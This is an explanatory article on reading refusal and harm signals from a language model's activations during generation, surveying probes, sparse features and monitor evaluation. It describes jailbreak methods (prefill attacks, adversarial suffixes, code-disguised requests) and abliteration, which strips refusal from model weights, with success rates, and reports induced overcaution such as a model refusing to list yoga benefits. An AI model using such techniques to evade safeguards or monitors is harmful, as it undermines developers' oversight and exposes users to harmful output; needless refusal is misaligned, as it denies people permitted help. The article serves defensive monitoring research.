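# Monitoring refusal and harm signals inside a language model as it generates text

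## How a model's internal state can be read while it writes

Activation monitoring means reading the numbers inside a language model as it generates text, and using them to judge what the model is likely to write next. These numbers can carry information that has not yet reached the words, which are all that a content filter checks. The two most important signals here are a refusal signal, which tracks whether the model is disposed to refuse, and a harm signal, which tracks whether the model represents the request, or the text so far, as harmful, regardless of what it then does. A monitor can read both at every step of an answer, so it can check whether a signal lasts as well as how strong it is.

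### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes all the tokens so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds, and a monitor can take a new reading of the model's internal state in each one.

In each round, the model turns the token into a list of numbers (a vector) and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. It has 4,096 numbers in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models that *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies.

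A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information along by adding to it and reading from it. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the activation $x$ of token $i$ at layer $l$ changes in two stages:

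$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

Attn is the layer's attention part, which fetches information from this token and all earlier ones. MLP is a small network that processes only this token. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into probabilities for the next token.

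Whatever a layer adds to a token's stream stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The next token gets a new stream, and information from earlier tokens enters it only through attention. For a refusal signal at token 1 to be present at token 200, the layers have to write it again, and they can fail to.

### From an activation to a single number

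Four thousand numbers per token per layer are too many to watch. The usual way to reduce them is to pick a direction, meaning a fixed vector of the same length as the activation, and to measure how far the activation extends along it. For an activation $h_t$ at token $t$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, that measure is the projection

$$s_t = h_t \cdot v$$

A monitor computes the reading at each token by multiplying the model's activation vector and a direction vector entry by entry, then adding up the results. In two dimensions, an activation of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. If the direction stands for refusal, 2.6 is the refusal reading at that token. Researchers usually get such a direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests.

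There is some choice in how to do this. Yang and colleagues give each layer its own direction, compute the dot product at every layer and average over all $L$ layers, which again leaves one number per token:

$$\bar{s}_t = \frac{s_t^{(1)} + s_t^{(2)} + \cdots + s_t^{(L)}}{L}$$

Here $s_t^{(l)}$ is the dot product at layer $l$.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, instead used a linear probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations that computes their weighted sum plus a constant. They then mapped the result to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as a probability of refusal. Because of such choices, a reading of 0.4 on one scale isn't comparable to 0.4 on another. Comparisons mean much only within the same model, layers and direction.

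One reason to take these numbers seriously is that the direction affects whether the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues found that erasing a refusal direction from the residual streams of 13 open chat models reduced refusals of harmful requests, and that adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

### Refusals and ways around them

Developers train chat models in several rounds to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. The refusals tend to be formulaic, and they contain phrases like "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" so often that many experiments count refusals by searching for such phrases. A known weakness of this method is that an answer can apologise and still contain the harmful material.

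A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks rewrite the request persuasively or present it through a persona. Others spread it over several turns of conversation or hide it inside code. Another kind appends an adversarial suffix, which is a string of odd-looking text that an automated search has found to work.

The prefill attack is simpler. A prefill is text placed at the start of the model's answer, and the model must continue from it. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* suggests using one to enforce an output format such as JSON or to keep a character consistent in role-play. An attacker instead uses it to supply the first words of a compliant answer to a harmful request. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 tokens of harmful prefill were enough to cut refusal rates from nearly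 100% to below 10% on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accept prefills, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), but anyone who runs an open-weight model can still use them.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) proposes that the first few words matter so much because safety training mostly raises the probability of a refusal in the first few tokens, a problem it calls shallow safety alignment. If the answer begins another way, little remains to turn it back into a refusal. A prefill replaces those first tokens directly, a suffix search can target them, and random sampling may occasionally produce a different opening by chance.

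The signal is also concentrated just before the answer begins. A chat program wraps each message in formatting tokens, and the group that marks the start of the model's turn is called the assistant header. In Llama 3.1, it consists of a marker that ends the user's turn, the word "assistant" between two more markers, and a pair of line breaks. These tokens are the same in every conversation, yet Zhang and colleagues found that the activations there carry an unusually clear harm signal. A monitor's reading therefore depends on which token it is taken from, as well as on what the text is about.

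Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before the final answer, and the answer depends on both the request and the whole trace. Users cannot always see the trace. Anthropic, for example, encrypts Claude's reasoning steps before returning them to API users. A monitor attached to the running model can read its internal state during both the trace and the answer.

### Is a fading signal a warning?

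A refusal signal that is strong at the start of a response and weak later may mean that the model was going to refuse and now is not. Yin and colleagues saw something similar in several poorly aligned reasoning models. On harmful requests, the refusal score climbed during the reasoning trace and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer.

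A fall in the refusal signal can also have other explanations. A model that has already written "I can't help with that" may have nothing left to refuse while it lists some helplines. And if safety training acts mainly on the opening tokens, the signal might fade after the opening in every answer. A fall is only a warning if the signal falls more often, earlier or further in answers that turn out harmful than in other answers.

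Testing that takes an exact definition of "fading". For readings $s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_t$, there are four simple ways to sum up the series so far:

- The current level is the latest reading, $s_t$.
- The longest run is the largest number of consecutive tokens with readings above a chosen threshold.
- The fall from the highest value so far is $\max_{j \le t} s_j - s_t$.
- The average is the sum of the readings divided by $t$.

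The table shows six example readings, 3.0, 2.8, 2.5, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.3, beside the same numbers in reverse order. The threshold is 1.

| Summary after six tokens | Falling series | Reversed series |
|---|---|---|
| Current level | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Longest run above 1 | 4 tokens | 4 tokens |
| Fall from the highest value so far | 2.7 | 0 |
| Average | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The longest run and the average are the same for a signal that collapses and one that builds up, so neither can detect a decline by itself. The current level distinguishes these two series, but not a collapsed signal from one that was never there. The fall can make that distinction. A question about bread recipes might read 0.3 throughout, which would give a fall of 0, compared with 2.7 for the falling series. The fall can also reveal a decline earlier. After the fourth token it is already 1.8, while the current level, 1.2, is still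 above the threshold. However, the fall is sensitive to noise, and one abnormally high reading at the first token will make everything after it look like a decline.

Persistence here means how long and how strongly a signal stays above a chosen threshold during generation. The longest run above the threshold measures duration but not strength. Decline means a fall from an earlier level in the same response. A signal can decline and still persist. For example, one that drops from 3.0 to 1.5 and stays there has declined by half but remained above a threshold of 1.

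*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how long refusal signals persisted in diffusion language models. Such a model starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, fixes a few, and repeats, rather than writing from left to right. At each of these denoising steps, the researchers added up the probability that the model gave to a set of refusal words, such as "sorry". They set a threshold from the model's behaviour on harmless prompts, and defined persistence as the longest unbroken run of steps above it before the model fixed a word in place. In LLaDA, one of their two models, persistence averaged 21.28 steps for safe answers and 7.41 for unsafe ones. Refusal words were also the model's top candidate at some point in 98% of the unsafe answers, so their appearance alone did very little to predict whether an answer would be safe.

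That is a good argument for measuring duration. It is weaker evidence for monitoring activations in an ordinary model, because Wang and colleagues read output probabilities and counted denoising steps rather than tokens. The result is also partly expected, because nearly all of LLaDA's safe answers to plain harmful requests were stock refusals, so the word "sorry" should stay probable for a while before the model settles on it.

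### Refusal signals and harm signals move differently

Like a fall in a refusal signal, a rise in a harm signal is worrying, because it suggests that the text is becoming harmful as the model writes it. The corresponding summary for a harm signal is the rise from the lowest value so far, which is 2.7 for the reversed series in the table.

The harm signal and the refusal signal are distinct. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal but leave the harm signal largely intact. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports an almost complete separation in a multilingual model. The cosine between the direction for harm and the change that accompanies a refusal was at most 0.10 in absolute value at every layer, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The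 harm signal was clearest in the middle layers, while the refusal-related change kept growing into the late ones.

The separation between the harm and refusal directions varies by layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the two directions closely aligned around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and well apart in the late layers, so separate readings of harm and refusal in that model have to come from the late layers.

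Chua and colleagues also show why it might help to monitor both the refusal signal and the harm signal. They tested CodeAttack, a jailbreak that disguises a harmful request as a programming task. While the model processed the prompt, both signals stayed close to their low values on harmless requests. A monitor that detects only a fall in the refusal signal could miss this attack, because that signal was low from the start. Once the model was writing the harmful answer, the harm signal rose to a moderate level, which a second monitor could detect. The test somewhat overstates how well such a monitor would work, because the researchers took the response readings at the token where the signal peaked for each type of attack, and nobody can know in advance which token that will be when monitoring a live response.

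### Measures of success

Three measures recur in the experiments. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer, usually as judged by another language model. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. The AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

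The attack success rate describes the model, with whatever defences it has, and the other two measures describe the monitor. AUC does not depend on any threshold, as Google's *ROC and AUC* explains, so it is useful for comparing signals measured on different scales. A working monitor needs a threshold, however, and a high AUC does not guarantee a good one. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service that handles a million harmless conversations a day would flag 10,000 of them.

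## Finding a direction for refusal or harm

Researchers have several ways to turn examples of harmful and harmless prompts into a direction. One takes the difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts. Another trains a probe to tell the two sets apart, and a third splits each activation into thousands of features and picks out the relevant ones. Any of these methods can produce a direction that separates the examples well but measures something other than refusal or harm.

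### The difference of means

The usual recipe for a refusal direction comes from Arditi and colleagues. They took 128 harmful instructions from AdvBench and similar collections, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They ran each model on both sets and recorded its activations at the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. For layer $l$ and token position $i$, the difference of means is

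$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(p)$$

where $x_i^{(l)}(p)$ is the activation for prompt $p$. Dividing $r$ by its length gives the direction $v$ of length 1 that a monitor uses for its projections.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts have activations (4, 3) and (2, 5), and two harmless ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The averages are (3, 4) and (0, 0), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Each prompt's score is the dot product of its activation with this direction. The harmful prompts score 4.8 and 5.2, and the harmless ones score −0.2 and 0.2. A new prompt with the activation (3, 1) scores 2.6, just on the harmful side of 2.5, the midpoint between the two groups' average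 scores.

Each combination of layer and token gives a candidate direction, so a model with 32 layers and five formatting tokens has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested them on 32 further prompts of each kind. They chose a direction that reduced refusals when removed and caused refusals when added, with little other effect on the model's behaviour.

### Removing and adding the direction

The two interventions are simple operations on the activation:

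$$\text{removal: } x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v \qquad\qquad \text{addition: } x' = x + r$$

Removal subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction. In the example, the activation (3, 1) has a reading of 2.6, so removal subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08). That leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has a reading of 0. Addition moves the harmless activation (1, −1) to (4, 3), which is the same as the activation for one of the harmful prompts.

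Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and token, but added it only at the layer it came from. They tested removal on 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which the unaltered models refused. With the direction removed, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. They tested addition on 100 harmless instructions. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

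Such tests matter because a direction can separate two sets of prompts without affecting refusal. If the harmful prompts happened to be longer, a direction that tracked length would separate the two sets well, but removing it probably wouldn't stop the model from refusing.

In Llama-2 7B, however, something besides this direction could still stop a harmful answer. Arditi and colleagues also edited the models' weights so that no layer could write along the direction, which has the same effect as removing it and is now commonly called abliteration. On 159 harmful requests, the attack success rate for the edited Llama-2 7B was 79.9% without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) but 22.6% with the default one. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference.

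### Training a probe

A logistic-regression probe uses the same kind of labelled activations, but it learns its direction by correcting errors. It gives each activation a score between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, which acts as the direction, and $b$ is a constant. With $y = 1$ for harmful examples and $y = 0$ for harmless ones, training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the average of

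$$-\,y \log p(x) - (1-y)\log\big(1-p(x)\big)$$

This loss is large when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label. To reduce the loss, each training step adds a multiple of the average of $(y - p(x))\,x$ to $w$, and the same multiple of the average of $y - p(x)$ to $b$.

If $w$ and $b$ start at zero, all four prompts in the example score 0.5, so the errors are 0.5 for the harmful prompts and −0.5 for the harmless ones. The average of error times activation is (0.75, 1). With a multiple of 1, the weights become (0.75, 1) and the constant stays at 0. These weights point in the same direction as the difference of means, (3, 4).

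The second step differs because the harmful prompts now score above 0.99, while the harmless ones score 0.44 and 0.56, so nearly all the remaining error comes from the harmless prompts. The constant falls to about −0.25 and the weights tilt slightly, to (0.78, 0.97). A difference of means weights every example in a group equally, whereas training a probe gives more weight to the examples with larger errors. This helps when the two groups are scattered unevenly, but it can also make the probe rely on coincidences in the training data.

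In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each kind of harm, such as employment scams or weapons. They used ten harmful prompts for each kind and ten harmless ones from Alpaca. Probes on the residual stream averaged 0.89 accuracy on held-out data from the same collections, but only 0.60 on harmful requests and school maths problems from other collections, where guessing would give 0.5. Probes on the attention output did only slightly better on the new data, at 0.65.

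The words that set off the probes suggest that the probes learned accidental patterns in their training prompts. One weapons probe gave a score of 0.94 to "the" and 0.93 to "Halifax". With thousands of weights to fit and only ten prompts of each kind, many accidental patterns will separate the two sets.

### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions without any labels, and then describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. In the notation of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, the two stages are

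$$f(x) = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first stage computes the strengths of all the features, $f(x)$, and the function $\phi$ sets most of them to zero. The second stage rebuilds the activation from the features that remain. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training minimises

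$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. He et al. instead penalise the number of active features. For Qwen3-1.7B, they trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, with targets of 80 or 160 features active at a time.

Suppose a two-dimensional dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 units of (1, 0) plus 4 units of (0, 1), for a total strength of 7. It also equals 5 units of (0.6, 0.8) alone, so the penalty favours the single feature because its total strength is only 5.

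Researchers still need labelled examples to work out which features relate to refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) scored each feature by how often it was active just before the answer began. The score was the share of refused harmful prompts that activated the feature, minus the share of answered harmless prompts that did. They then averaged the directions of the ten highest-scoring features.

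He et al. used a single feature, which they identified from one refused request for hacking instructions. Adding it to Qwen3-4B's activations raised refusals of unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive caution, from 68.5% to 95%, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from 3.2% to 51.6%. The feature can produce refusals, but a strong reading on it would not show that a refusal was warranted.

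Sparse features can also help explain a high refusal reading. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* looked for features in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B that would most increase the refusal reading at layer 15. For a question about getting a client to pay for a service, these features included ones for scams and fakes. When the researchers added the scam feature to the prompt's activations, the model refused to explain how to scam people, although the prompt hadn't asked for that. The study covered only three handwritten prompts, all chosen to be close to the border between refusal and compliance.

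### One direction or many?

The title of Arditi and colleagues' paper attributes refusal to a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until it met three conditions: removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left harmless answers largely unchanged. They then searched for sets of perpendicular vectors $b_1, \ldots, b_N$ for which every combination

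$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \cdots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

controls refusal, leaving out the case where every $\lambda_i$ is zero. They call such a region a concept cone, and they found cones with more than one dimension. A difference of means is therefore only one of many directions that can control refusal.

Two perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because removing one at an early layer can change what later layers add along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues checked for this by intervening on the model, and still found several directions that did not affect one another.

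Joad and colleagues compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B. Some were refusals of harmful requests, and others were refusals of requests that lacked information or were beyond the model's abilities. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. This makes a large difference to a monitor, because at a cosine of 0.5, a shift of 4 units along one refusal direction adds only 2 to a reading along the other.

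Adding any of the 11 directions still had much the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often. Removing a direction had a more selective effect. Without the safety direction, the model made almost no safety refusals but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of incomplete, unsupported and similar requests. Joad and colleagues explain these results by proposing that all kinds of refusal share a core set of features and that each kind also has its own.

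Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, measured how widely refusal is spread over sparse features. They ranked the features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B by how closely their directions matched the refusal direction, then removed top-ranked features individually and in groups. On prompts that the model normally refused, they measured the rate of harmful compliance, counting only answers that were both unsafe and coherent. Removing a single feature raised the rate to at most 0.04, and the average effect was below 0.002. Removing the top 800 features together raised it to 0.15, and removing 1,600 raised it to 0.22. With 3,200 removed, only 31% of the answers were coherent.

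This is compatible with He and colleagues' success with a single feature. If hundreds of features contribute to refusal, removing one takes away only its small share, but an experimenter can add as much of a single feature as they like.

Sparse features also do not necessarily give better control than one ordinary direction. Luo and colleagues also changed the activations along the refusal direction at layer 20 alone. At the largest matched size of change, this produced a harmful compliance rate of 0.50, compared with 0.21 for removing 1,600 features. One direction seems able to summarise much of what many features do, at least in this model.

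The evidence therefore supports using a single direction as a practical summary, but a monitor that relies on one may underestimate other kinds of refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction (2026)* also found that in reasoning models, the written reasoning carries part of the refusal.

### Separating harm from refusal

Models usually refuse harmful instructions and accept harmless ones, so comparing the two sets mixes harm with refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the two signals by studying harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the activations for these exceptions with the activations for harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted.

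They read the activations at two places, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting tokens. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful instructions without those formatting tokens, which suggested that refusal partly forms there. The exceptions tended to fall into different groups at the two tokens:

| Instruction | Closer group at the last instruction token | Closer group at the last prompt token |
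|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the last instruction token, the grouping depended on whether the request was harmful, while at the last prompt token it depended on whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues also tested neighbouring tokens, and only the last instruction token showed the grouping by harmfulness in all their models. They therefore took a harm direction from that token and a refusal direction from the last prompt token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

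Another possible explanation for the table is that the model represents harm at both tokens but sometimes misjudges it by the end of the prompt, then refuses or complies based on that judgment. Adding either direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Zhao and colleagues instead followed the request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model normally answered "Certainly", and either subtracting the harm direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

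Adding the harm direction changed the answer as a change in perceived harm should. Adding the refusal direction favoured "No" in both cases, which is consistent with it promoting words of refusal. The test is less conclusive about whether the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm intact, because this push towards "No" could hide a change in that assessment.

A monitor's designer needs to know whether the monitor measures refusal or harm. A monitor meant to detect harm but built on the refusal direction will tend to miss harmful requests that the model accepts and flag harmless requests that the model refuses.

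The harm signal barely changed when Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful instructions. They turned it into a classifier called Latent Guard, which had an accuracy of 75% on persuasive jailbreaks against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. But harm directions varied more between categories of harm than refusal directions did, so a harm monitor needs examples from many categories.

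### Harmful intent in 12 models

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) looked for a harm signal in 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families, with a base, an instruction-tuned and an abliterated version from each.

The directions came from 100 harmful AdvBench prompts and 100 harmless Alpaca prompts. One was a difference of means. Another came from adjusting $w$ to maximise

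$$U(w) = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sigma\big(w \cdot (x_i - x_j)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a harmful example, $x_j$ is a harmless one, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of each. The function $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve that a logistic probe uses, so $U$ is high when harmful examples score above harmless ones. $U$ is a smooth approximation to the AUC.

On test prompts that included three collections absent from the training data, the optimised direction had a mean AUC of 0.982 and the difference of means had 0.975. The gap was larger at a false positive rate of 1%, where the optimised direction detected 79.7% of harmful prompts and the difference of means detected 70.6%. Two dedicated safety models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, detected 93.2% and 99.6%, but each is a separate model with at least 7 billion parameters. Reading activations added only about 4 milliseconds to computation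 the model already performs.

Each abliterated model's AUC was within 0.003 of its instruction-tuned counterpart's. The edit that suppressed refusal left the harm signal almost unchanged, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' separation of harm from refusal.

Llorente-Saguer tested only single, cleanly formatted English prompts, not adversarial suffixes, requests that escalate over several turns or more varied styles of harmful request. The study included larger models, up to 9 billion parameters, only from the Qwen3.5 family. The readings came from prompts, so they are not direct evidence that the signal works while a model is writing an answer.

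### How layer, token and training data change a reading

How easily harm can be read may depend on the layer. Llorente-Saguer found that in the Qwen2.5 models, the AUC of both directions dropped below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20, although it was far higher at the best layer. The effect of an intervention also varies by layer. Luo and colleagues found that removing the top 800 refusal features from Gemma-2-9B led to harmful compliance of 0.08 when they were removed at layer 10 and 0.29 at layer 30.

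The choice of token can matter just as much within one layer. Llorente-Saguer compared a harm direction computed from the prompt's last token with one computed from the largest values across all its tokens. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart (a cosine of roughly 0.3), but each still had an AUC above 0.9 on activations extracted for the other. Removing the last-token direction changed the other method's AUC by at most 0.02. Two monitors can therefore both detect harmful prompts well while measuring largely different things.

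A more basic problem is that the reading may depend on which word or punctuation mark the token is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks (2026)* examined harm directions from the last instruction token, the position that Zhao and colleagues recommend. In 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of that token explained the readings. Comparing prompts with the same ending would help show how much of the signal is about harm.

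Differences in punctuation between datasets can cause the same problem. All the AdvBench prompts in Llorente-Saguer's data ended in a full stop, compared with about 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts. A classifier using only the final punctuation had an AUC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting any directions, but anyone who combines these popular datasets without doing so may build a detector of full stops instead of harm.

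Better-matched examples can also separate refusal from harm. Luo and colleagues took the average activations for prompts that the model refused and subtracted the average for harmful prompts that it answered, so that harm was less likely to explain the difference. Chua and colleagues did something similar with the model's answers, averaging activations over the first 32 tokens. They obtained the harmful answers by removing the prompt-based refusal direction. Their refusal direction was the average for refusals minus the average for harmful answers, and their harm direction was the average for harmful answers minus the average for harmless ones.

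At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, these answer-based directions stayed aligned with the corresponding prompt-based ones, which gives some support for using a prompt-based direction to monitor an answer. But refusals and harmful answers also differ in wording, so an answer-based refusal direction may partly track phrases such as "I'm sorry".

Some directions also work on data unlike their training data. Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a refusal direction from one language with safety training transferred to others. Transfer between kinds of task may be less complete. According to *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), a refusal direction from tool-use cases was more specific to tool use than one meant to cover both tool use and conversation.

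Further training can also make an old direction unreliable. Llorente-Saguer found that Gemma-3's harm direction differed by 73 degrees between the base model and the instruction-tuned one. At a false positive rate of 1%, the base model's direction detected only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the tuned model. A newly fitted direction detected 75.1%, so the harm signal was still present.

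## How the signals change during an ordinary response

Researchers usually compute refusal and harm directions from prompts, so anyone using them to monitor an answer needs to know how they normally behave while the model is answering. In chat models that answer without a reasoning trace, much of what distinguishes a refusal appears in the opening. How much can still be read after that depends on the model and on which signal the monitor uses.

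### Safety training acts mostly on the opening

The best-known evidence that safety fades along an answer comes from output probabilities. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models that developers had started from. They took 330 harmful instructions, obtained a harmful answer to each from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fed these answers to both versions one token at a time. At each position $k$, they measured how much the two versions disagreed about the next token:

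$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer before position $k$, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. This measure, the KL divergence, is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. If there are only two possible next tokens, and the chat model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% while the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.9 × log 9 − 0.1 × log 9, or about 1.76.

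In both pairs, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

Qi and colleagues give two reasons why training would have this effect. First, people who write example answers do not naturally write ones that start harmfully and then refuse. Second, reinforcement learning scores answers that the model itself produces. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for what it would write after one.

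The opening alone also has a large effect on the rest of the answer. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but only to 2.1% when the researchers made every answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot". That model has had no safety training, but it was trained on a lot of text in which an apology is followed by no help. A refusal reading taken after such words may therefore partly reflect the words themselves.

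Harmful openings have the opposite effect, even when they are only a few tokens long. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the chat version of Llama 2 7B completed 42.1% of the answers harmfully. With 40 tokens, it completed 57.0% harmfully, so the first five tokens accounted for most of the effect.

Fine-tuning gives further evidence that the opening of a response matters. Training the same chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. The early steps of that training changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens the most. When the researchers penalised changes to the first five tokens much more than later ones, the rate reached only 4.6%.

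This concentration results from how developers train models, and other training can change it. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows, then trained a chat model on them, varying the length of the harmful part up to 100 tokens. Afterwards, the chat model differed from the base model much further into harmful answers. When the response was prefilled with 40 harmful tokens, attacks succeeded 4.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% without this training.

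*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, with a staged version. It measured how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers in three models. Between token positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training. Standard training therefore still has an effect after the opening of a response, but a weaker one than at the start.

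These measurements all concern what the model is likely to write. Two models can give similar probabilities for the next token while their activations differ, so we can't tell from shallow training alone how long a monitor's signal will last.

### What a monitor can read after the first token

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *ForeSight*. They trained a classifier to predict whether a finished answer would be harmful, using only the activations from just after the model generated its first token. Three other language models judged the finished answers, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed.

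Most entries in an activation have little to do with safety, so the method first trains a linear probe at each layer with a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero. The method keeps the entries with the largest weights, groups those that tend to rise and fall together, and averages each group. A small neural network then makes a prediction from the averages. For Llama-3.1-8B on HarmEval, a set of 550 harmful prompts, the method reduced 92,160 activation values to 648.

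The researchers then applied the first-token classifier to later tokens without retraining it. It stayed predictive on both models, though its performance was fairly steady on Llama-3.1-8B and declined at later positions on Qwen3-8B. The classifier did worse on activations from before the first token, which suggests that the model's choice of first token adds information that the prompt alone doesn't provide.

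The decline on Qwen3-8B is weak evidence of a fading signal, however, because that model produced few harmful answers. All three judges called 159 of Llama's HarmEval answers harmful, but only 9 of Qwen's. ForeSight was 98.9% accurate on the Qwen test set, but so was a text classifier whose scores were the same as if it had labeled every answer safe. The published figures fit a test set of 94 answers, only one of them harmful. With so few harmful answers to detect, a fall in accuracy would mostly reflect false alarms on harmless ones.

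Such a decline could also occur because activations at the first token differ from those in the middle of a sentence, whatever the topic. A classifier trained on first-token activations can lose accuracy on mid-sentence ones even if the information is still there in another form. Training a new classifier at each position would help separate the two explanations.

ForeSight's first-token reading still partly reflected the prompt, since its false alarms often came from sensitive prompts that the model went on to answer safely. It also missed some harmful answers that were surrounded by warnings, and some jailbreaks that used role-play or hypothetical framing.

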